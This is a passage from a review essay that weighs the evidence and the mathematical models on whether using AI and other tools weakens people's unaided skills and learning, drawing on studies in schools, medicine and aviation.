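Krakauer calls a tool *complementary* if people keep what they learned with it after it is gone, and *competitive* if they become more dependent on it the more they use it. In his mathematical model, the difference depends on how much users had learned before they got the tool and on the tool's *transparency*, meaning how much of its workings they can reconstruct in their heads. An abacus is highly transparent, and experts eventually calculate on an imagined one. A navigation app is less transparent because it gives the turns without the reasoning behind them.

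Krakauer's explanation works well for maps and abacuses but fits other cases less well. A pocket calculator hides its working as thoroughly as a navigation app does, yet it did little harm in classrooms. The 747 pilots had all been trained extensively in navigating by radio beacon, so earlier learning alone did not preserve their skill. Krakauer would answer that even experts lose their skills when they use an opaque tool, but that makes the calculator's small effect harder to explain. He also estimated where each tool belongs on his map of good and bad tools, because the data to calculate it do not exist.

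A simpler explanation, which covers most of the evidence, is that skills last when something keeps people practising them. People who use an abacus practise arithmetic as they do so. Schools kept pupils practising after calculators arrived by continuing to teach and test mental arithmetic. But nobody makes drivers regularly find their own way, and the airlines let pilots practise manual flying without making sure that they practised navigation.

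The effect on skill also depends on which part of the job the tool takes over. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, but the flight computer kept track of the whole plan, which was the skill the pilots were weakest in. Margondai and colleagues make a similar point about generative AI, which can compose an argument, while earlier tools mostly took over storage and calculation. They hypothesize that this might make AI more harmful than calculators were, but only tests of people who have used AI can confirm it.

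### The person and the tool as one mind

All of this evidence depends on testing people without the tool, and one could object that this is the wrong test, since nobody judges astronomers by what they can see without a telescope. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some tools are literally part of a person's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as someone else would recall it. They argued that if the notebook is always at hand, easy to use and automatically trusted, it does the same job as memory and should also count as part of his mind. On this view, a driver with GPS has lost nothing, because the GPS is part of an extended mind that navigates better than any unaided driver did.

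This is right for many skills. If someone's phone works every day for the rest of their life, a weaker mental map of Montreal will hardly affect them, even if it would show up on a test taken without the phone. They can spend the time they would have needed to learn the city on something they care about.

But the argument holds only while the tool is available, and the consequences of losing it vary greatly. A driver whose phone dies arrives late, while a crew that loses its instruments at night may have a few minutes to recover a skill they last used years ago. Average reliability is misleading here, because people who rely on a tool that works 99.9 percent of the time get almost no practice at managing without it.

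The tool also has to be reliable. The faulty altimeter was available throughout, and 12 of the 16 pilots trusted it for too long. Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, which is one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Margondai and colleagues point out that a language model's answers often need checking, so a careful user can't meet that condition. That user consults the model as they would a colleague. Checking an answer takes much of the same knowledge as producing it, so the people who most need to catch the model's mistakes may have stopped practising and lost some of the knowledge they need to do it.

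Finally, Otto's notebook contains only what Otto put there. He decides to go to the museum, and the notebook supplies the address. A more capable assistant might suggest a better museum, book the ticket and eventually plan the whole week. Otto might enjoy the week more than any he had planned himself. Together, Otto and the assistant would then be very capable, but Otto would have little say in what they did.

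## What AI assistance does to later unaided performance

Researchers have let people work with AI, taken it away, and compared their performance with that of people who never had it. In most of these experiments, people who let the AI produce the answers did worse afterwards than people who had worked alone. People who asked it for explanations mostly did as well as those who had worked alone, and some learned more. Nearly all the tests came within minutes or weeks and covered the same kind of task, so they are much weaker evidence of a lasting or general decline than of a short-term decline on that kind of task.

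### Learning less and losing a skill

Suppose two groups can each solve 50 out of 100 fraction problems. One group practises alone for an hour and the other practises with a chatbot. On a test without AI, the first group then solves 70 and the second solves 60. The chatbot group has learned less, but it is still better at fractions than before practising. If it had solved only 45, it would have lost skill. An experiment with only a final test cannot show whether the chatbot group learned less or lost skill, because it scores lower than the other group in both cases.

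Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, makes this point about fact-checking tools and adds that a test given straight after the AI is removed may measure a short-lived effect, such as annoyance at losing it. Supporting a claim about skill requires a later test on new problems, which few of the experiments so far include.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 US participants on a paid research platform. In the first, everyone got 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, with each problem and its solution already loaded, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants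 could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The table shows how each group did on the final three problems, when no one had access to AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
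|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who couldn't do fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group could pass that screen by copying the AI's answers. Including people dropped for failing an attention check, the AI group lost 6 of its 191 members and the control group lost 43 of 163, so the control group had lost most of its weakest members before the comparison began.

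For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave everyone a short pretest before the AI appeared and used it to decide whom to exclude, this time removing about 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions it had already seen, then removed it as they did the AI, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not.

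The persistence claim in the paper's title has less support than the performance claim. It rests mainly on the third experiment, in which 168 people each answered three questions with no money at stake.

At the end of the second experiment, participants with access to the AI reported how they had used it. The 61 percent who said they mainly wanted answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who said they asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group's 77 percent. The harm seems to fall mainly on people who had the AI do the work.

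But people chose how to use the AI, and the 12 percent who didn't use it solved 89 percent of the problems. They scored 12 points higher than the control group, though their experience was practically the same. People who turn down free help evidently already differ from the average, and people who ask for answers may differ in the other direction. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was only three easy problems, which is a crude measure of skill and an even cruder one of how much someone cares about a paid online task.

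People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so the AI group may have done worse because it missed 11 or 12 problems' worth of practice, or because it had stopped trying. Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that after people watch an AI finish a problem in seconds, doing one by hand feels slower and more tiresome than it did before. They tested everyone straight after removing the AI, so the effect could have worn off by the next morning.

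### Practising with AI and being tested without it

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested whether practice still improves pupils' exam performance when they practise with AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second with a program that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a tutor, built on the same model, that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solutions.

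During practice, the pupils with the open chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and those with the guided tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the exam without AI, the open-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while the guided-tutor group did about as well as the control group. This suggests that the guided tutor did not harm pupils' unaided performance, but their practice gains did not carry over to the exam.

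The same can happen to adults learning on the job. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports on a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic. They gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then tested what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which engineers need to know how to do when they supervise an AI that writes code. The task used a programming library that was new to the engineers, so the AI group's lower score reflects less learning rather than a loss of existing skill. With 26 people in each group, the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

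Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured skill both before and after assistance. Their 124 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the right place for one object and cost the participant a little of their bonus. One group could get help cheaply, a second paid more for it, and a third had no access to it.

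All three groups improved. The group without AI gained 1.95 correct placements a minute, the group with expensive help 1.66 and the group with cheap help 1.32. One would expect this order if help replaces practice, but the difference between the highest and lowest gains was not statistically significant. In the final round, the three groups were equally accurate, though the group that had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

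The share of time people spent working on their own weakly predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked for help did not. Time spent working alone was not randomly assigned, so the link may exist only because keener participants both worked alone more and improved more. If working alone did cause the improvement, someone could ask for help often and still learn, provided they struggled with each puzzle first.

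Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity in 54 people who wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with neither. Margondai and colleagues report that connectivity between brain regions was lower in groups with more outside help, and that in the first session 83 percent of the language-model group could not accurately quote from the essay they had just produced. A published comment has since documented problems with the analysis. Even if the quoting result holds, people remember little of a text they didn't write, and failing to quote it does not show that they would write a worse one unaided a month later.

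### People who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result from the Turkish trial. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored about 63 percent, compared with 56 for the rest. A week later they were still ahead, by 54 to 50, and they also wrote better essays unaided.

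Two features of this experiment probably explain the difference. The first is that most students used the chatbot as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to classify 61 percent of AI users as working with the AI and only 9 percent as having it do the work for them. The students who delegated handed in better essays on the first day, but their advantage was gone a week later. That fits the pattern in the other experiments, although this group had only about seven people.

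The second is time. Students in both groups spent the same time learning on average, so those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading. At home, though, a student who finishes early can stop. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared maths word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by about 31 percent relative to graph problems. Even if a chatbot's good explanations help students learn more per minute, they may learn less overall because they study for less time.

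Sometimes the two effects may cancel out. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) compared 75 students in a course on mathematical proof who were given AI support early with 78 classmates who were given it later. While only the first group had access, it scored about 2.6 points higher on homework. On the midterm, which everyone sat without AI, the first group averaged 70.0 and the second 71.5, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI support did no detectable harm to midterm performance, but it made homework scores a poorer guide to what students knew.

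Some of the better results come from courses where teachers shaped the AI tool. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations on assessments that students mostly took with pen and paper. The plausible range is 0.06 to 0.59, so the benefit could be trivial or substantial. Claims of benefit need as much checking as claims of harm. One widely shared paper on how ChatGPT helps learners had collected more than 500 citations before its retraction, according to TechSpot's *Major ChatGPT education study retracted after flaws found*.

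The University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial in which about 100 law students pulled together source materials, applied them to a client's problem and then revised a memo. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early in the process did better later, even without it. They may have started the later tasks with a clearer understanding of the law.

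Contractor and Reyes mention two more trials. In one, by Cruces and colleagues, adults with less education kept some of their gains on a follow-up task without AI. In the other, by Autor and colleagues, a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Under the registered plan for *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers were to repeat the drafting tasks after three months, a long gap for this field. A senior lawyer can probably see why the AI's draft is better than the one they had in mind, but a junior lawyer may not be able to.

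The best-known case of workers keeping their gains when AI is unavailable comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which studied customer-support agents with an AI tool that suggested replies during chats. During the tool's occasional outages, agents who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than they had before they got it. If they had merely been passing on the AI's replies, their speed should have fallen back to its old level.

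Outages are short, and the firm did not plan them as an experiment, so this evidence can't show what would happen after a year without the tool. The job is also unusually well suited to learning from AI. Customers keep having the same few problems, so an agent who has read a good answer to the billing question fifty times will remember it. The agent also still has to run the conversation and decide whether the suggestion fits, unlike a student who photographs a worksheet.

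### Thirty months in Chinese schools

Most of these experiments lasted hours or weeks, but Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county for 30 months. About 80 percent had started using AI by June 2025, at different times. They compared the change in each student's scores after the student started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never did. The two groups had nearly identical scores before the first group started.

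Within six months, the AI users' homework scores rose by 18 percent and their average time per assignment dropped from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent. Students who had used AI for two years or more scored 24 percent lower on the high school entrance exam and 18 percent lower on the college entrance exam. Losses on the monthly exams grew with use, from about 5 percent for students who reported using AI for less than an hour a week to about 30 percent for those who reported five hours or more.

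As in the fraction experiments, the losses were concentrated among students who seemed to be having AI do the work. Of the students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished their homework faster than the quickest students without AI. The rest took about as long as non-users, got higher homework marks and did as well in exams.

The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* reports that monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, more than four times the benefit found in a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. The fall looks this large partly because the scores are averages across seven to nine subjects. Such averages vary less between students than marks in a single subject do, so any change is bigger when measured in standard deviations. For mathematics alone, the fall is 0.84 standard deviations, which is still very large.

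These students were not randomly assigned to use AI. Demombynes suggests that a student whose parents leave to work in another city might start using AI and also fall behind for reasons unrelated to it. Strömberg and colleagues reply that scores almost never fall this far among students who don't use AI, so such events are unlikely to explain most of the effect.

Other details are harder to reconcile with a simple causal explanation. The time saved on homework was only 5 or 6 percent of weekly study time, which seems too little to lower exam scores by a fifth unless students were also outsourcing other work or following less in class. The losses also were not largest in the subjects where students used AI most. Two-thirds reported using it for mathematics and only 30 to 40 percent for subjects such as politics and geography, yet scores fell by 22 percent in mathematics and by an average of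 27 percent in the social sciences.

The dates when students started using AI, which they reported themselves, are a more serious problem. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that five months of use lowered exam scores by about 25 percent in early 2023 and by 16 percent in mid-2025, and they suggest that students or teachers had adapted. But the earliest estimates rely on students who said they started in September or October 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the county, came out in August 2023. It is hard to see what these students could have been using to outsource so much homework. Either many of the early dates are wrong or something other than AI was lowering those scores.

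The results for 2025, when most students had a capable chatbot on their phones, still stand, and the effect is in the same direction as in the Turkish trial. But the study is better evidence that unsupervised AI use harms learning than of the size of the harm. The students may also not have noticed the harm. Strömberg and colleagues point out that in the Turkish trial, pupils who did worse in the exam did not think they had done worse or learned less.

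### Doctors who had the skill already

Students who outsource their homework fail to learn something. The most cited evidence that people also lose skills they already have is a study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can flag suspicious spots in the video. Lenharo reports that each of the Polish doctors had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies and had access to the AI on some days but not others.

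Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these in the three months before the AI system arrived, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the counts as 226 of 795 examinations before and 145 of 648 after, by 19 doctors. If the AI caused the drop, about six in every hundred patients had an adenoma missed that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

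Exposure to AI may not have caused the fall in adenoma detection. Margondai and colleagues summarise the published criticism. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they were likely to have. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which also strongly affects detection. And the number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though both would be expected to if the doctors had become worse at spotting growths.

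The speed of the change also makes deskilling in the ordinary sense unlikely. These doctors had years of practice and were still doing some examinations without AI every week or so, and well-practised skills don't usually fade that fast. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. Liu and colleagues suspect something similar about the people who solved fraction problems in their study. A lapse of attention can harm a patient just as a lost skill can, but it should be much easier to reverse.

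A newer trial from Norway did not reproduce the drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study, and told Lenharo that the Polish study needed confirmation.

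Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent after it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was practically the same as their first, so months of having the AI point out polyps had left their unaided performance little changed.

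For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is just narrow enough to make a fall as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths. But these doctors got no benefit from the AI and may never have relied on it. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone. Like the Polish study, the Norwegian trial had no comparison group that never used AI. Together, the two studies leave open whether AI has made any doctor worse at colonoscopy.

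### How long the losses last and how far they spread

Only a few researchers have tested people some time after they used AI. Barcaui (2025) ran a randomised trial in which business students at a Brazilian university studied a topic with or without ChatGPT. About 45 days later, those who had used it scored 11 percentage points lower on a test of what they remembered. The blog post *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026) rightly objects to people on social media citing this as proof that the damage is permanent. The students who used ChatGPT may have learned less to begin with, and Barcaui did not test whether a few evenings of revision would have closed the gap.

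Repeated use might do more harm than a single session, but the evidence for that is also thin. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims in conversation with an AI. They did better with the AI's help, but their judgments before it joined in did not improve over the four weeks. Their accuracy on new claims straight after using it fell from week to week. The study had no group that never used the AI, so boredom could explain the decline just as well. Trattner also cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who gave people AI help with a series of linked decisions and found no loss or gain in performance after the help was removed.

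None of these experiments shows that using AI for one thing makes people worse at another. Liu and colleagues found losses in both fractions and reading, but in different people, each tested on the kind of problem the AI had just been solving for them. To show a general decline, researchers would have to find that using AI for emails, say, made people worse at arithmetic. The Chinese exam results come closest, since scores fell even in subjects where fewer students reported using AI, but that study's dates are doubtful.

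The clearest case of working adults forgetting how to do parts of their jobs comes from automation without AI. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team followed accountants at a firm that had automated part of their work. When the accountants lost the system after using it for more than a decade, they found that they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. ChatGPT is four years old, so nobody could have run an equivalent study on it yet.

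## How reliance and skill loss can reinforce each other

People who delegate a task practice it less, and as their skill declines, they have more reason to delegate it. For example, a tax adviser might let an AI system draft a third of her client letters. Because she writes fewer letters herself, she gets slower and makes more mistakes. The AI's drafts then look better by comparison, so she hands over half of the letters, and later most of them. Each time, she compares the AI's drafts only with her last few letters, so she gives up most of her writing without ever deciding to.

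Unused skills fade, but there is less evidence that people delegate more as a skill fades. Krakauer cites an experiment in which people who had looked up some answers online became more likely to look up others. Krakauer also cites descriptions of airline pilots who rarely fly by hand, lose confidence and then prefer the autopilot. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which developers' acceptance of its suggestions rose from 30 to 34 percent over six months, and less experienced developers accepted more. But habit could explain the online searches, and the developers may have accepted more suggestions because they had learned what Copilot is good at.

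This kind of loop can also stop on its own. Suppose the adviser delegates 10 more letters in every hundred, which lowers her skill by 5 points, and losing 5 points makes her delegate 4 more. Those 4 lower her skill by another 2 points, which makes her delegate 1.6 more. The increases keep shrinking, and the total levels off at about 17 letters. If losing 5 points made her delegate 12 more instead, each increase would be bigger than the last and she would end up delegating everything. Several groups have modeled the loop mathematically, and their results depend heavily on how strong they assume this feedback is.

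### Two equations for skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow one person who faces many similar tasks. Two numbers describe the person at any moment. Skill, written $\theta$ (theta), measures how well they do the task alone. It runs from 0, the level they fall back to without any practice, to 1, the best possible performance. Delegation, written $p$, is the share of tasks they hand to AI, so $p = 0.3$ means three tasks in ten. The two numbers change over time $t$ as follows:

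$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\,\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\, p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\,\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big]$$

The bracketed term in the skill equation is practice minus forgetting. Practice is the share of tasks the person still does, $1-p$, times their remaining room to improve, $1-\theta$. Forgetting is the share they delegate, $p$, times their current skill, $\theta$, times a decay strength, $\Delta$.

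The bracket in the delegation equation compares the person's error with the AI's. Each error is the distance from perfect performance, squared so that big shortfalls count for more. The AI's skill, on the same scale as the person's, is $\theta_a$. The person delegates more when their error is larger than the AI's and less when it is smaller, and the constant $\kappa$ (kappa) sets how quickly they adjust. The factors $\theta(1-\theta)$ and $p(1-p)$ keep $\theta$ and $p$ between 0 and 1.

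If the AI's skill is 0.5, the decay strength is 2 and delegation is fixed at 0.3, practice and forgetting balance when $0.7(1-\theta) = 2 \times 0.3 \times \theta$. Skill then settles at about 0.54, whether the person starts as a beginner or an expert. With delegation fixed at 0.36, it settles at 0.47, so a small difference in habits leads to a small difference in skill.

The result is very different when people can adjust how much they delegate. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a skill of 0.5, the same as the AI. Ana delegates 30 percent of her tasks and Ben 36 percent, and because the AI is exactly as good as they are, neither has a reason to change at first. But Ana's practice term is 0.35 and her forgetting term is 0.30, so her skill slowly rises above the AI's. She then delegates a little less, practises more and improves further. Ben's practice term is 0.32 and his forgetting term is 0.36,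 so his skill falls below the AI's and he delegates more. Eventually Ana has full skill and delegates nothing, while Ben has no skill and delegates everything.

A system is *bistable* if it can settle in either of two lasting states, depending on where it started. There is a balance point between Ana and Ben at skill 0.5 and delegation one third. A boundary runs through that point, and everyone who starts on its high-delegation side ends up where Ben does. The boundary rises with skill, so experts can delegate more than beginners without ending up there, while even modest delegation is enough to lead someone who has barely begun to learn to Ben's state.

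A better AI system moves the boundary. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the balance point moves to skill 0.8 and delegation 0.11. Ana, who would have kept her skill with the weaker system, now ends up where Ben does, though she has done nothing differently.

### What happens as the AI approaches perfection

The fadeout scenario assumes AI that outperforms people at almost everything, which in this model means an AI skill close to 1. Huang and Vishnoi prove that as AI skill approaches 1, the boundary falls towards zero at every level of human skill. In the limit, anyone who delegates any of the work eventually delegates all of it.

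This result doesn't depend on the pessimistic decay strength of 2. At that value, for someone with a skill of 0.5, one delegated task removes twice as much skill as one task done by hand adds. The largest review of unused skills suggests slower forgetting, with half the gains in accuracy lost after about half a year. If such a skill took a few weeks to build, its decay strength would be well below 1. The table uses the balance point formula to show, for both cases, how much work a person exactly as skilled as the AI can delegate before their skill starts to decline.

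| AI skill | Decay strength 2 | Decay strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 9% |

If forgetting is slow, the person who matches an AI of skill 0.8 can hand over most of the work and still keep the skill. But both columns fall towards zero, so slow forgetting allows this only while the AI has clear weaknesses.

The theorem also establishes the eventual outcome but not how long it takes to arrive. An expert who delegates very little to a perfect AI stays close to full skill for a long time, because the AI's advantage over them is tiny. In the equations, halving that small share of delegated work roughly quadruples the time before the decline speeds up, which for some people could be longer than a career.

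As the slide into reliance becomes more certain, it also does less harm to a person's results. Huang and Vishnoi show that AI can improve someone's results at first and still leave them worse off in the long run than someone who never used it. In their model, anyone can reach perfect performance through practice, but a person who delegates everything stays at the AI's level. The long-run loss is large if the AI's skill is 0.5, but at 0.99 it is almost nothing and takes a very long time to appear. Someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 and never uses AI overtakes an AI of skill 0.5 after 0.7 units of the model's time, one of skill 0.8 after about 5 units, and one of skill 0.99 after about 103, but never overtakes a perfect AI.

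Under the scenario's premise, people who lose their skills still produce work as good as before. The model supports the prediction that they would become dependent, but not that their work would get worse.

### Collapse, and why stepping back may not undo it

Krakauer models a similar loop using different quantities: competence, his word for unaided performance, and reliance, the tendency to hand a step to the tool. His basic equations include the tool's availability, from 0 (nobody can get to it) to 1 (always at hand), but not the quality of its work. In the model, people hand more steps to the tool when it is available and their competence has dropped below a threshold, which he sets at 0.5.

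When availability is 0.6, the equations have two stable states, one with competence at 0.99 and the other at 0.19, with an unstable point between them at 0.67. Two people with the same access to the same tool can therefore stay in different states indefinitely, only because their competence differed when the tool arrived.

As availability rises, the skilled user's competence hardly changes at first, and is still about 0.9 when availability is just under 0.87. Above that point the skilled state disappears and competence drops to about 0.07. Lowering availability to 0.8 or 0.6 does not restore competence, because the dependent state is stable there too. Competence returns only when availability falls below about 0.38. This is *hysteresis*, meaning that an effect persists until its cause is reduced well below the level that produced it. If a firm's staff had lost their skills under constant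 access to AI, removing the AI every other day would restore almost none of those skills.

The more a person has already learned, the more access to a tool they can have without becoming dependent on it. In the model, someone who never learned the task becomes dependent once availability passes about 0.38, while a well-trained person does not until it passes 0.87. Krakauer uses this to explain why adults who learned arithmetic before they owned a calculator can still do it by hand decades later. He predicts that someone with the same calculator but no earlier training would never be able to.

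That protection works only with transparent tools, such as an abacus. The equations cap people's competence at the tool's transparency, so with a sufficiently opaque tool everyone's competence collapses, including experts'. But the cap applies even to steps people do without the tool, and Krakauer also applies it to their starting competence. An expert navigator who buys an opaque GPS device therefore starts the simulation as a poor navigator. The finding that expertise gives no protection against opaque tools largely follows from how the cap is applied. A real navigator doesn't lose their existing skill by buying the device, and can keep practising with landmarks and the sun.

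The two states also depend on how sharply people respond to losing competence. In Krakauer's baseline, a fall in competence from 0.6 to 0.4 more than triples the pull of the tool. Halving that sharpness in his equations, so that the same fall multiplies the pull by about 1.8, leaves only one end state at every level of availability. People would then lose competence gradually as the tool became more available, and regain it if availability fell. Krakauer himself finds that the two states merge when competence takes enough effort to build and maintain, though people then do badly at every level of availability. Nobody has measured the sharpness, so his figures of 0.87 and 0.38 can't serve as safety limits.

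### The claimed threshold at 0.85

Park and colleagues make the most specific claim, that human capability collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85 percent of human expert performance. Their equations resemble Huang and Vishnoi's but add a term for social pressure, so that people delegate more when others do. They also assume that learning requires some existing skill, which slows relearning from near zero.

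The threshold comes from a simulation of a hundred people, who start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10 percent of their tasks. Their skill and delegation then change over 200 steps, with some random noise. Average skill stays above 0.80 when AI capability is below 0.80, but it ends at 0.59 when capability is 0.85, at 0.16 when it is 0.90, and at 0.045 when it is 0.95. The threshold is the capability at which final average skill falls most steeply.

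In the underlying equations, the skilled state remains stable until AI matches the best human performance, at a capability of 1. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse, at 0.85, to random fluctuations that push people over the boundary between the two states. The 0.85 figure must also depend on where the simulated people start, because AI outperforms people with a skill of 0.8 as soon as its capability passes 0.8. In the supplementary analysis, which uses the equations without noise, a population that starts at 0.95 and delegates almost nothing keeps nearly all its skill at every AI capability below 1.

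To apply the threshold to real systems, Park and colleagues divide an AI model's scores on four tests, including medical licensing and bar exams, by the scores of human experts. On this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold were real and these tests measured the right thing, the world would have passed it more than three years ago. Skills would not collapse immediately, because they take time to fade. But a bar exam tests only a small part of a lawyer's work, and Park and colleagues treat these ratios as upper bounds.

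The claim of irreversibility is weaker still. Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of AI-free practice to recover. Their supplement gives a recovery time of about 2,000 units, but elsewhere the paper gives about 78 for the same relearning rate. The larger figure seems to come from the very slow start of relearning, even though relearning speeds up in the equations as skill returns. At their baseline rates, skill falls from 0.8 to 0.05 over about 92 units of full delegation, then returns to 0.8 about 82 units after the AI is removed. In this model, people stay dependent because the AI is still available and better than they are, not because they have lost the ability to relearn.

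### How little data the models rest on

Park and colleagues estimate forgetting rates for four fields, each from one data point. For each field, they choose the rate that reproduces the measured decline over the period in which people used the tool. A model with one adjustable number will always fit one observation, and they acknowledge that these fits have "zero degrees of freedom".

Some of the observations do not measure forgetting. Park and colleagues enter the Turkish pupils' lower exam scores as a 17 percent loss of capability, though the pupils may only have learned less. For navigation, they turn a correlation of −0.68 among drivers into a decline of about 30 percent, but a correlation measures how closely GPS use and decline went together, not how large the decline was. For aviation, they treat 38 percent of pilots failing a task as a 38 percent loss of skill. They take the colonoscopy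 rate from the Polish study, but the later Norwegian trial would have given a rate close to zero.

Park and colleagues' larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international school assessment, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Their model has three parameters and accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation in 102 scores. Since no survey measured how much schoolwork pupils delegated, they use the share of people online in each country as a stand-in. But Indonesia, for example, went online later than Sweden and also differs from it in many other ways that could affect scores. Almost all of the data also predate ChatGPT.

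Even a perfect fit to these scores would not support the feedback loop. The calculation treats internet adoption as an external input, so falling skill has no effect on delegation. Only the skill equation remains, and a model of this kind has a single end state when delegation is set from outside. Park and colleagues rightly say that current evidence does not support the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. They also say that it supports their decay rates, but this overstates the evidence, given where those rates come from.

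Huang and Vishnoi make no comparable claim. They explain how to estimate their parameters and illustrate the method with data for one learner, which they say are invented. The example gives a decay strength of 2.38, but because the data are invented, this is not evidence for 2 or any other value.

### Which assumptions create the trap

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, delegation keeps changing as long as the person and the AI differ in performance. If the AI is even one percent better, the person delegates more and more until they do none of the work themselves. Real people often stop well before that. They may enjoy the work, dislike explaining it to a chatbot, or have a client who insists on a human. If such reasons consistently led people to do some of the work themselves, the loop between reliance and skill loss would weaken. If the reasons were strong enough, only one end state would remain.

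The person in Huang and Vishnoi's model also delegates at random. Even when the AI's performance varies from task to task, the person responds only to its average performance and doesn't pick the tasks it does well. An accountant who gives the AI all the routine entries and keeps the disputed ones may stop delegating more once the work is divided to suit both her strengths and the AI's, and so keep practising the harder part of the job.

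In one variant of Huang and Vishnoi's model, people learn from reading the AI's answers, as customer-support agents seem to have done. This raises the skill level of the low-skill state but doesn't remove that state. If people learn from the AI twice as strongly as they forget, those who delegate everything end up with two thirds of the AI's skill, which with an excellent AI might be more than they had before. In another variant, overestimating the AI makes dependence more likely. The loop disappears only in the extreme case where the quality of the AI's work depends entirely on the user's skill, since a less skilled user then gets nothing extra by delegating. Huang and Vishnoi proved some of these results and only simulated others, including the version with several skills.

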